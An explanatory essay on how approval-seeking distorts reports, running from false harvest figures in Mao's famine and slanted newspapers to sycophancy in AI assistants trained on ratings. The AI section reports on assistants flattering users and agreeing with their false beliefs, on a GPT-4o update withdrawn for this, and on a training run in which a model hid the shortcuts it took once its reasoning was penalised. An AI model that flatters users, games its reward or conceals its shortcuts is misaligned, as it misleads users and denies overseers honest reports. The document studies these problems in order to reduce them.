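| Share of the harvest the state took | 61% |
| Farm production | 45% |
| Rules for setting purchases | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The effects overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The estimate for exports is sensitive to the method, since an earlier version by Kasahara and Li put it at 12%. Where the exported grain came from may have mattered more than how much was exported. If the poorest fifth of counties had been excused from supplying grain for export and the others had made up the difference, deaths would have fallen by 6%.

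The table has no separate row for false reports because they could have acted through several of the causes it lists. They raised the share of the harvest that the state took, made it seem that China had grain to spare for export, and encouraged the cut in planting. They also made rigid quotas more dangerous, since a quota based on last year's invented harvest is too high even before this year's crop fails. None of these studies isolates how many deaths false reports caused, so rigid quotas and exports are better seen as contributing to the famine together with false reports than as alternative explanations.

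### Did Mao know?

The historian Frank Dikötter, who has worked in Chinese party archives, disputes the idea that Mao didn't know what was happening. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, he writes that officials sent Mao many reports about the countryside, some of them handwritten. The journalist Jasper Becker, reviewing Dikötter's book on the famine, says the archives confirm that the leaders knew what was happening throughout. Ó Gráda finds that the same book also supports another reading, in which Beijing was slow to grasp the scale of the disaster.

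Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao knowingly accepted millions of deaths. They point out that peasants were the party's main supporters, that famines had helped to bring down earlier dynasties, and that Mao lost much of his authority in 1962 when the party reckoned with what had happened. These are good reasons to think he didn't want a famine, but they don't show that he was unaware of it. The idea that Mao was deceived also suited the government, which after the famine blamed local officials for having exaggerated harvests, as Meng and colleagues note.

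Thomas Bernstein takes a middle position in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006). In late 1958 Mao condemned officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food, and he recognised that some people had starved. He identified pressure on officials to prove they weren't "rightists" as a major cause. In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, he clashed with the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had written him a long letter criticising the Leap and the false harvest reports. Mao purged Peng, began a new campaign against "rightists" and revived the policies he had condemned. In spring 1960 he again expressed concern about deaths, but did too little to stop them.

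Bernstein's account fits the evidence best. The cut in planting makes it hard to believe that Mao understood in early 1959 the true state of the harvest. But by that summer he had read a letter of warning from Peng, one of his most senior colleagues. The letter didn't mention famine, and Mao's response to it made it more dangerous for anyone else to warn him.

Mao could change his mind when bad news reached him on another subject. In 1958 he ordered the country to exterminate sparrows because they ate grain, although biologists warned that sparrows also ate the insects that destroyed crops. People killed about two billion of them. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Campaigning for Extinction* that the killing caused about a fifth of the fall in crop yields and nearly two million deaths. In November 1959 the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on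 what sparrows eat. Mao read it and called off the killing within four months. He may have found it easier to admit a mistake about sparrows than to admit that the Leap had failed.

The full reversal came after 24 October 1960, when Mao learned about Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died. He sent colleagues around the country to investigate and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent part of early 1961 in his native Hunan and saw how false the harvest reports had been. That year China imported 5.8 million tons of grain, up from less than 0.1 million, and sent far less out of the worst-hit provinces. Fan and colleagues estimate that excess deaths fell from about 10 million to 2 million.

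### Discounting flattery and wanting to believe it

In Prendergast's model of yes-men, the boss knows that her employees shade their reports and corrects for it, so her estimates are less precise but right on average.

In 1958, the 22 provinces together reported about 2.25 times their real harvest. A leader who knew this could have divided every report by 2.25 and got the right total. But he would still have put Shandong's harvest at 22 million tons instead of 12 million, and Jilin's at less than 3 million instead of 5 million. He might have sent help to the wrong places, but he would have had no reason to believe there was a surplus and plant less grain.

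Mao's government discounted the reports, but far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million in the worst case, but the actual figure was 200 million. Fan and colleagues attribute such errors to wishful thinking. Inexperience could also explain the first error, since officials had never lied on this scale before, but it can't explain why Mao punished Peng for offering a correction. A leader who had discounted too little by mistake should have welcomed it.

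A boss who wants to believe what he hears also gives subordinates more reason to exaggerate, because they can all look better by claiming more. If he instead discounted every report by the usual exaggeration, an official who inflated his figures as much as everyone else would gain nothing, just as Holmström's employees gain nothing from the effort employers expect of them. The central government encouraged exaggeration by setting high targets, and officials who claimed to have met them were repeating Mao's own hopes to him as fact. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2022) finds that from 1958 the government assigned most counties unrealistically high yield targets, which led to excessive grain collection and famine.

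The reports were also useful to him whether or not they were true. According to He and Wu, he needed record harvests to silence colleagues who opposed his plans, and Fan and colleagues say he thought some competition over them was good for morale. A leader in that position has little reason to look for more accurate figures, even when they exist. Xue Muqiao, who directed the National Bureau of Statistics, had advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the genuine numbers in case the central government asked for them.

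## Do news outlets slant their reports toward what their audience already believes?

Readers reward a newspaper they approve of by buying it, and they can cancel their subscriptions if they disapprove. Most readers can't easily judge its accuracy, because they rely on it to tell them about events they didn't see. An editor may therefore do well by telling them what they already believe. Economists have proposed two explanations for why readers would reward this. They may enjoy hearing that they are right, or they may want the truth and take agreement as a sign of a good newspaper. These explanations lead to different conclusions about whether competition reduces slant.

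### Readers who enjoy being right

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like news that fits their beliefs and that newspapers can supply it through slant, which means choosing facts, words and emphasis that favour one side. In their example, two newspapers report a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one, and quotes a gloomy economist. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", mentions a rise of only 0.2 points without giving the new rate, and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist.

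In the model, a newspaper receives data d and adds slant s, so its report is n = d + s. A reader who believes b and pays a price P gets

satisfaction = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where u is the basic value of having a newspaper, χ measures her dislike of slant, and φ measures her dislike of news that contradicts her. The report that pleases her most is a weighted average of her belief and the data:

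n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ)

If the two dislikes are equally strong, the best report is halfway between what readers believe and what the data show. For example, if readers think the economy shrank by 1% and the data show it grew by 3%, the story leaves the impression of 1% growth.

Suppose everyone in town shares that belief and a second newspaper opens. It prints the same slanted story, because moving closer to the data would please readers less, so the two papers compete only on price. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this wherever most readers agree, for example about a foreign country. A commentator who lives on payments from like-minded subscribers would be in much the same position, since a rival could take his subscribers by charging less but not by being more accurate.

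Competition makes slant worse when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the two dislikes are again equally strong. A single newspaper slants toward the middle, provided that readers' beliefs are close enough together for it to serve them all. Two rivals slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of even their most extreme readers. If the left-wing newspaper moved to the middle, its share of readers would rise from 50% to 62.5%. But it would earn less overall, because it would become a closer substitute for its rival and the price it could charge would fall from 3 to about 1.9.

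This result depends on newspapers competing on price. An outlet that is free and funded by advertising can't charge more for being different, so it has less reason to slant its reports beyond what its audience believes.

Anyone who reads both newspapers can undo much of the slant. In the unemployment example, one newspaper reports that the rate is 6.3% and the other that it rose by 0.2 points, so a reader of both can work out that it used to be 6.1%. This works because newspapers on opposite sides leave out different facts. When all readers share a belief, every newspaper leaves out the same facts, so reading a second one doesn't help. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does. But the ordinary readers in their model read only one newspaper, so they don't get this benefit.

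### Readers who want the truth

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) argues that slant can arise even when readers want only accurate news. Readers don't know how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be always right or just guessing. She expects a newspaper that is always right to confirm the claim with probability 0.8, and one that guesses to confirm it with probability 0.5. If the report confirms the claim, her trust that the newspaper is always right rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If the report contradicts it, her trust falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. These are reasonable conclusions, but a neighbour who thinks the claim only 20% likely will draw the opposite ones from the same reports, so the two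 may end up buying different newspapers even though both want the truth.

Suppose a newspaper that was always right would confirm a reader's belief in 80% of cases. A newspaper with no information of its own would soon learn to confirm it just as often, so she could learn nothing about a newspaper's quality from whether it agreed with her. Weak officials similarly learn to make popular choices as often as able ones do.

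A well-informed newspaper faces the same temptation as the engineer with bad readings. Suppose it knows that the claim is false, cares only about her trust, and expects her to take its report at face value. If she never learns the truth, it does better by confirming the claim. If she does learn the truth before deciding whether to renew her subscription, a newspaper that was right ends up with 67% and one that was wrong with nothing. The table shows how large the chance of her finding out has to be before the honest report is better for the newspaper:

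| How sure the newspaper is that the claim is false | Chance of discovery needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| Certain | 33% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 60% | 71% |

Rival newspapers can bring about that discovery. If each has a separate 15% chance of publishing conclusive evidence in time, one rival isn't enough to keep the newspaper honest, even when it is certain. Three rivals give a 39% chance of discovery, which is enough for the certain newspaper but not for one that is only 80% sure. The rivals need different owners, because a single owner could keep the evidence out of all of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant where readers get independent evidence of the truth, and find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant.

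Evidence doesn't have this effect on readers who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, because they already know roughly how their newspaper slants the news and like it that way. Even readers who want the truth may never get the evidence they need to judge a report. Voters learn who won an election within weeks, but they may never learn whether a tax cut caused the growth that followed it, so competition between newspapers is likely to do more to keep reports of results honest than reports of causes.

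### Accuracy or confirmation?

Both theories predict that people will choose like-minded news, so their ordinary reading habits can't show which motive drives the choice. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) separated the motives by letting people see what a newspaper had left out.

In late 2021, researchers told American voters about a report from the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of legislation. The report estimated that a Democratic plan for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Boston Herald* had published one article that gave only the job losses and another that gave both figures. Half the participants heard about the first article and half about the second. A parallel experiment used a Republican health care plan. One *Herald* article on that plan had reported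 that over 20 million more people would be uninsured but not that the deficit would fall. Participants in both experiments could then sign up for a weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s articles on economic policy.

About 18% or 19% of participants signed up when they had heard about a balanced article. The table shows how that share changed, in percentage points, when they had heard about a one-sided article instead, with 95% ranges:

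| What the *Herald* left out | Trump voters | Biden voters |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that helped Democrats | +0.5 (−3.6 to +4.5) | −8.6 (−11.9 to −5.3) |
| A fact that helped Republicans | −5.2 (−10.0 to −0.4) | −2.6 (−6.4 to +1.2) |

People who cared only about accuracy would have avoided both kinds of bias. Those who cared only about confirmation would have been keener on a newspaper that favoured their own side, but there was no significant sign of that either. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the two motives are about equally strong. The ranges in the table are wide, though, and for Trump voters alone the difference between the two kinds of bias is not quite statistically significant.

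Participants on both sides recognised that the one-sided articles were less accurate, including those that favoured their own party. They could tell because they had seen both of the original figures, whereas ordinary readers seldom know what an editor left out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some people tolerate a bias they can see. It doesn't show how much like-minded news is read by people who sincerely trust a source because it agrees with them.

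### Do newspapers follow their readers or their owners?

After modelling reputation, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro measured slant in 433 American daily newspapers, which had about 74% of the country's daily circulation. *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) uses the speeches of members of Congress in 2005 as its standard. For example, Republicans called the tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

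A program picked out the 1,000 phrases that best distinguished the parties. For each phrase, the researchers estimated how politicians' use of it varied with how Republican their constituencies were. They then counted the phrases in each newspaper's news articles and estimated how Republican a district would be if its member of Congress used them in the same way. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the ratio for the more conservative *Washington Times* was 1.3. The method compares newspapers with each other, so it can't show which came closer to the truth.

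Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers in more Republican areas used more Republican language. Differences in readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant within states, while differences between owners explained only 4%, which was not statistically significant. The 22% figure understates readers' influence because the measure of slant is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to politicians whose leanings had already been measured, about 63% of the variation in scores was noise. If the same is true of newspapers, at most 37% of the variation is real, and readers' politics account for about three fifths of that.

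Newspapers' slant could match their readers' politics because the newspapers shaped those politics. To test this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used only the differences in readers' politics that went with church attendance in earlier decades, which a newspaper's choice of words is unlikely to have affected. The relationship between slant and readers' politics remained about as strong, and it also held among newspapers with the same owner.

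The study considers whether local journalists simply share their neighbours' views, without pandering, by estimating how slant affects profit. A newspaper that moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18% of its profit before fixed costs, though the estimate is imprecise and the true loss could be close to zero or as high as 38%. Reporters' and editors' salaries come to roughly 10% of profit before fixed costs. By the 18% estimate, a newspaper whose staff disagreed with its readers would therefore gain by replacing them unless suitable journalists cost almost three times as much. This also gives editors a financial reason to hire people who agree with their readers, and such people can write slanted news without doubting it.

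Few of these newspapers had a competitor in the same city, so the study is evidence that newspapers with a local monopoly slant their reports toward their readers' beliefs. It doesn't test whether competition increases slant.

Owners may play a larger role than the estimate suggests. Within the margin of error, they could explain up to about 13% of the variation, or a third of the variation that isn't noise. Chopra and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that owners' political agendas do affect the news.

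In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared local television stations bought by the conservative Sinclair Broadcast Group to others in the same markets. After the purchase, Sinclair's stations covered more national politics and less local politics, shifted to the right, and lost a few viewers. An owner who wanted only to please the existing audience would have had no reason to make these changes.

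### Cable news can change what its audience believes

An outlet that persuades its audience can create the beliefs it later confirms. In the trust calculation, the reader who was 80% sure of the claim becomes 92% sure once a newspaper confirms it. If a new source then contradicts the claim, her trust in that source falls from 50% to 13%. Without the newspaper's confirmation, it would have fallen only to 29%.

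Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, measured persuasion using local differences in Fox News's channel number. People watch a channel more when its number is low, perhaps because they reach it sooner. Fox News started in the mid-1990s, when cable companies were adding many channels and often numbered them in the order they arrived, so its number varied from place to place for reasons that had little to do with politics. Places where Fox News had a lower number did not vote more Republican in 1996, before the channel had spread. Satellite subscribers in those places, who all had the same national channel numbers, did not watch more Fox News either.

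A typical difference in channel position led people to watch about 2.5 minutes more of Fox News a week, which raised the Republican share of their presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points. The estimated effect for MSNBC, which moved to the left politically from about 2006, was close to zero but imprecise.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers choose channels they agree with and gradually move toward the views they watch. They estimate that without Fox News the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The last two figures would be very large effects for a single channel. They also depend on extrapolating from the effect of a few minutes' viewing to everything the channel's audience watched, so they are much less certain than the original estimate of 0.3 points.

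In this model, Fox News would have attracted the most viewers with a much more centrist slant than it had. Its owners may have accepted a smaller audience in return for political influence. A smaller audience can also be more profitable, because cable companies pay to carry a channel, and one with devoted viewers can charge them more. The newspapers that slanted toward −1.5 and 1.5 also gave up readers to charge higher prices, so Fox's slant fits Mullainathan and Shleifer's account of competition as well as it fits a political agenda.

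### The Fox–Dominion record

A lawsuit against Fox News revealed what people at a news outlet privately believed, which none of these studies shows. On election night in November 2020, Fox was the first network to project that Joe Biden had won Arizona. The projection was correct, but it angered many viewers, and some turned to Newsmax, a smaller channel that was friendlier to Donald Trump's claim that he had won. In the following weeks Fox broadcast guests, including the lawyers Sidney Powell and Rudy Giuliani, who accused Dominion Voting Systems of rigging the election with its voting machines. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion, and in February 2023 its court filings made public messages that people at Fox had sent each other.

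In November 2020 the presenter Tucker Carlson told his colleague Laura Ingraham that Powell was lying. Ingraham replied that Powell was "a complete nut". When the Fox reporter Jacqui Heinrich corrected one of Trump's Twitter posts about Dominion, Carlson urged colleagues to have her fired. "It's measurably hurting the company," he wrote, adding that the share price was down. Rupert Murdoch, who chaired Fox's parent company, testified that some of his presenters had endorsed the claim of a stolen election. He agreed that he could have told them to stop inviting Giuliani but had not done so.

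The messages show what people at Fox knew and why they were afraid to say it, but they don't prove that everyone there knowingly misled viewers. Carlson told his viewers that Powell had produced no evidence, and some of the presenters who welcomed her most warmly may have believed her. Fox argued that a president's accusations were newsworthy and that Dominion had quoted the messages selectively. In March 2023 the judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false, but left it to a jury to decide whether Fox had known this or recklessly disregarded the truth. Fox settled the next month for $787.5 million, before a jury could decide that question.

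Competition made things worse here, as it does when audiences want confirmation. But viewers who wanted the truth could have behaved the same way. Someone who was almost certain that Trump had won would have taken the Arizona projection as a sign that Fox had become unreliable. Later evidence discourages slanted reporting only if the audience accepts that evidence. The official count should have restored Fox's reputation, but it couldn't do so among viewers who thought the count was fraudulent.

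Fox was punished through a lawsuit rather than by the market, and the settlement came more than two years after the broadcasts. The lawsuit was possible only because the false claims had damaged a company that could afford to sue. Libel law offers no similar remedy when a newspaper runs the headline "Turnaround in Sight" and leaves out the unemployment rate.

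## How far does this evidence carry over to AI systems trained on approval?

An AI assistant asked about intermittent fasting may say the evidence is encouraging if the user hints that it works, but tell a user who hints that it is a fad that he is right to be sceptical. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the evidence supports. The usual explanation is that developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, and people rate agreement highly. The fasting example comes from an economics paper, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), which shows that a company can have reason to build a sycophantic assistant even if nobody rewards agreement.

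### Answers that users don't check

In this theory, a company advertises how accurate its assistant is on one subject, such as mathematics, and a user asks about another, where the assistant may be less reliable. The company wants her to believe the assistant is as reliable on her question as advertised, because otherwise she may stop using it. The company decides in advance, through training, how the assistant turns evidence into answers.

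Suppose the mayor thinks a bridge can carry 100 tonnes, an estimate that is typically off by 20. She asks an assistant whose own evidence points to 120. An assistant as good as advertised would give its evidence 97% of the weight and answer 119.4. This one is much less reliable on bridges, so its evidence deserves only 30% of the weight and the honest answer is 106. (The weights come from Cheng and Reshidi's own illustration.)

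An unreliable assistant's honest answers therefore stay close to what users already think, and a bold answer looks like a sign of reliability. Gentzkow and Shapiro found the opposite for newspapers, but their newspapers only report whether a claim is true. When the answer is a number, a well-informed source tends to move further from the user's own guess. What the company should do then depends on how the mayor checks:

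| Which answers the mayor checks | The company's best answer |
|---|---|
| None | 110.8 tonnes |
| A random quarter | 107.1 tonnes |
| All | 106.4 tonnes |
| Mostly surprising ones | Between 100 and 106 tonnes |

In the last row, she checks about 2% of answers that are 2 tonnes from her estimate, 15% of those 6 tonnes away and nearly 25% of those 20 tonnes away. Any check is bad for the company, even if the answer was honest, because this assistant's honest answers are typically off by 17 tonnes, while those of an assistant as good as advertised would be off by 3.5. The company therefore gains by keeping answers close to her estimate, where she seldom checks. With these numbers, it shifts about 85% of them toward her estimate. Officials have a similar reason to make popular decisions when voters scrutinize unpopular ones most closely.

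The theory predicts that sycophancy will vary by subject. It should disappear where the assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised, and also where the assistant has almost no useful evidence, because its honest answers would then be so close to users' own views that the company has to spread them out. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which assistants more often adopted a wrong answer from a self-described expert on international law than on elementary mathematics. This fits the theory, but it could also be because mistakes in elementary mathematics are easier to recognise. Cheng and Reshidi don't test the theory on data, and they take users' checking habits as given.

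Even so, they give a good reason to doubt that removing rewards for agreement would end sycophancy. They warn that checking all answers equally often would only replace flattery with exaggeration. That change looks worthwhile in this example, since a mayor who checks a random quarter of answers gets an answer within about a tonne of the honest figure.

### How ratings shape an assistant

Training on ratings can also reward agreement directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices and score new answers. They then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

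*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes how Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared the reward model in 2019 to an incomplete contract, whose terms an agent can meet without doing what the principal wanted. The other parts match up roughly as follows:

| In institutions | In training on ratings |
|---|---|
| What the principal already believes | What the rater already believes |
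| How much the agent values the reward | How hard training pushes toward high scores |
| Whether the principal learns the outcome in time | Whether anything reveals the right answer before the rating |
| What the principal observes | The answer, and sometimes the written reasoning behind it |

The second row is where training may differ most from human incentives. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how stronger training magnifies a small bias among raters. In the standard version of the reward model,

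chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. Agreeing answers then score about 0.4 higher. If all agreeing answers score the same and so do all corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(strength × 0.4), or 1.5 for each unit of strength. The table starts from an assistant that agreed 20% of the time:

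| Strength of training | Agreement if raters prefer it 60% of the time | Agreement if raters prefer corrections 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | Under 1% |

Raters are no more biased in the bottom row than in the top row. The effect is much smaller if the assistant almost never agreed with the false belief before training, because there are then few agreeing answers for training to favour.

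Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer. They compared 64 agreeing answers with 64 corrections for each question, and the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Correct answers therefore seem to get higher ratings on most such questions. Even so, an assistant agreed with users' mistakes more often overall after RLHF than before.

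Raters may prefer a wrong answer because they find agreement kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, Shapira and colleagues expect more bias when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they haven't tested this. Using separate raters might help, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias. A company that looks for bad ratings by checking where raters disagree would then miss it.

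### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to their own questions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated assistant flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI initially judged that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, but it didn't measure how much each change contributed.

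Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and followed the users' response. It later called that decision "the wrong call". Like students who rate a course before they take the next one, users rated the advice before they could know how it would turn out.

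OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Few governments or universities could reverse a mistake that quickly, though this one was unusually easy to notice. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about it block a release even when user trials look good.

### Do people prefer flattery?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. (This is the computer scientist Myra Cheng, not the economist who wrote with Reshidi.) They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The figure seems to be in percentage points, because the study's charts show differences from a human rate of 39% on ordinary requests for advice. Another test used 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers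 had judged that the writer behaved badly. Models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only posts with that verdict.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Those it affirmed felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the assistant more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Some participants called it "objective" or "fair" when it had merely echoed them. Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model similarly think better of a newspaper that agrees with what they already believe, though people may also just enjoy hearing that they were right.

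The experiments compared affirmation with criticism. They included neither a neutral assistant nor a group that decided without an assistant, so they don't show whether an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off than no advice.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to bolster their confidence in that leaning.

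The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the participant's leaning. But it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

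Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, much as Holmström's employers subtract the effort they expect. People can still learn from the remaining 38% of the arguments. But when the more sycophantic assistant raised the supporting share to 77%, the gap no longer narrowed significantly. So flattery distorts decisions, and the ordinary assistant helped because it also supplied information, though an honest one might have helped more.

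They also found little sign that competition is making flattery worse. Participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and were, if anything, less keen to use it again. Among 102 other models, the share of supporting arguments showed no significant trend after 2024. People may prefer affirmation to criticism, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, without wanting more of it than they already get. They may also want different things from a short chat about a lottery ticket than from a conversation about a quarrel with a sister.

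In both studies, the content of flattery mattered more than its tone. Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer style didn't change how much affirmation swayed people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the balance of arguments predicted decisions better than compliments did. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes ongoing MIT research that varies tone and content separately, partly to find out whether a kind tone helps some people accept accurate advice.

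### How much do current models pander?

An average across models hides large differences between them. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote prompts about 349 factual claims in which the user seemed to believe the claim, doubt it or have no firm view. They removed prompts that offered new evidence, then used other AI systems to estimate how strongly each answer supported the claim. A score of 0 means that the answer didn't depend on the user's opinion, and 100 means that it moved as far as the user's opinion did. These are some of the results from August 2026:

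| Model | Developer | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 28 | 70 |

The scores use log-odds. Suppose a user who seemed undecided about a claim now seems 90% sure of it. An answer that had treated the claim as 50% likely would now treat it as 65% likely if the score is 28, and 82% likely if the score is 70.

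All 18 models in the study scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. For example, a doctor might say a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and ask for a report that supports discharge. An assistant can write the report and still question the premise, as an honest employee would. This kind of pandering will probably matter more as people give AI systems more work.

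The near-zero score for Claude Fable 5 in conversation shows that a leading model needn't pander much on factual questions. But an assistant that ignored good evidence might also score well. The test covers only single exchanges in English, and the exact scores depend on which AI systems act as judges, although the rankings barely change. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier test, from 2025, in which seven families of models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. That test used different questions and a different measure, so the two results don't show a trend.

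### Raters who can't judge, and penalties for candour

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training a model on human approval could lead raters to approve more of its wrong answers, because the answers became more convincing but no more accurate. The models they tested are now far out of date, and for much of mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with a proof checker or software tests. The problem remains where no such check exists, as with most personal advice.

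Developers can sometimes learn more about a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 13 October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A ruler who punishes bad news gets a similar result, because his governors stop reporting failed harvests. Google gave the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was a single accidental run, and it concerned candour toward developers rather than flattery of users, but it is unusually direct evidence that punishing an admission can hide the behaviour.

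### What changes when the agent is a trained system

Findings that depend on an agent's hopes for the future don't carry over directly to AI assistants, which have no career to protect. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, argue that human flatterers act deliberately, whereas sycophancy in AI comes from training data and design choices. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that rewards such as company shares can't readily motivate a system with no self-interest. Washington's judges stopped giving longer sentences before elections once they no longer had to run again, but an assistant that training has made agreeable will probably stay agreeable after the ratings stop. Giving it the equivalent of tenure after training would therefore come too late. Developers have to protect honesty during training, for example by not penalising what a model admits in its written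 reasoning.

Findings about which behaviour a reward favours do carry over to AI, because they don't depend on anyone intending that behaviour. A university that keeps popular instructors can end up with worse teaching even if none of them panders. Training on ratings can have the same result, although it alters one assistant instead of choosing among many people. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that agents shift their effort toward the tasks the principal measures, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI.

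In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the word "sycophancy" implies human motives, and that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. They suggest "agreeableness bias" as a more neutral term. Pandering, as defined earlier, requires only that the agent goes along with its audience when its own information points the other way. This is easier to establish for an assistant than for a person, because a researcher can ask an assistant the same question with and without the user's opinion, whereas no one could test what Earl Warren would have done about the loyalty oath in a year without an election.

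Users can guard against sycophancy by keeping their opinions out of their questions. Prendergast's theory implies that a boss should hide her opinion until the report is in, but employees often have other ways to guess it. Du and colleagues note that AI sycophancy mostly appears after users have revealed what they think. A neutral question should therefore prompt less of it, unless the assistant remembers the user's views from earlier chats. OpenAI found that such memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

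Another difference is that usually only the user sees an assistant's flattery, whereas in the Chinese experiment with hidden evaluators, colleagues noticed the work that graduates neglected while they courted a supervisor. Developers can partly make up for the lack of observers because they can collect many test answers quickly. The Pander Score alone drew on about 201,000 answers, while a university may need years of records to judge one instructor.

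Developers can also change the reward. Officials and advisers become more honest when their principals are likely enough to learn the truth in time, and a proof checker makes that almost certain. Where nothing can check the answer, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of about 0.4 would hold agreement at 20% however strong the training. The mayor has no equally precise way to correct her engineer's report. But developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, and strong training may produce answers that agree without triggering the penalty.

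A second opinion may help more with AI tools than with human advisers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) finds that AI tools that seek only the user's approval can lose their incentive to conform when the user consults two of them and chooses between them. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, by contrast, adding a second expert doesn't generally make either one more candid. The benefit with AI tools could be small in practice if both learned from raters with the same biases.

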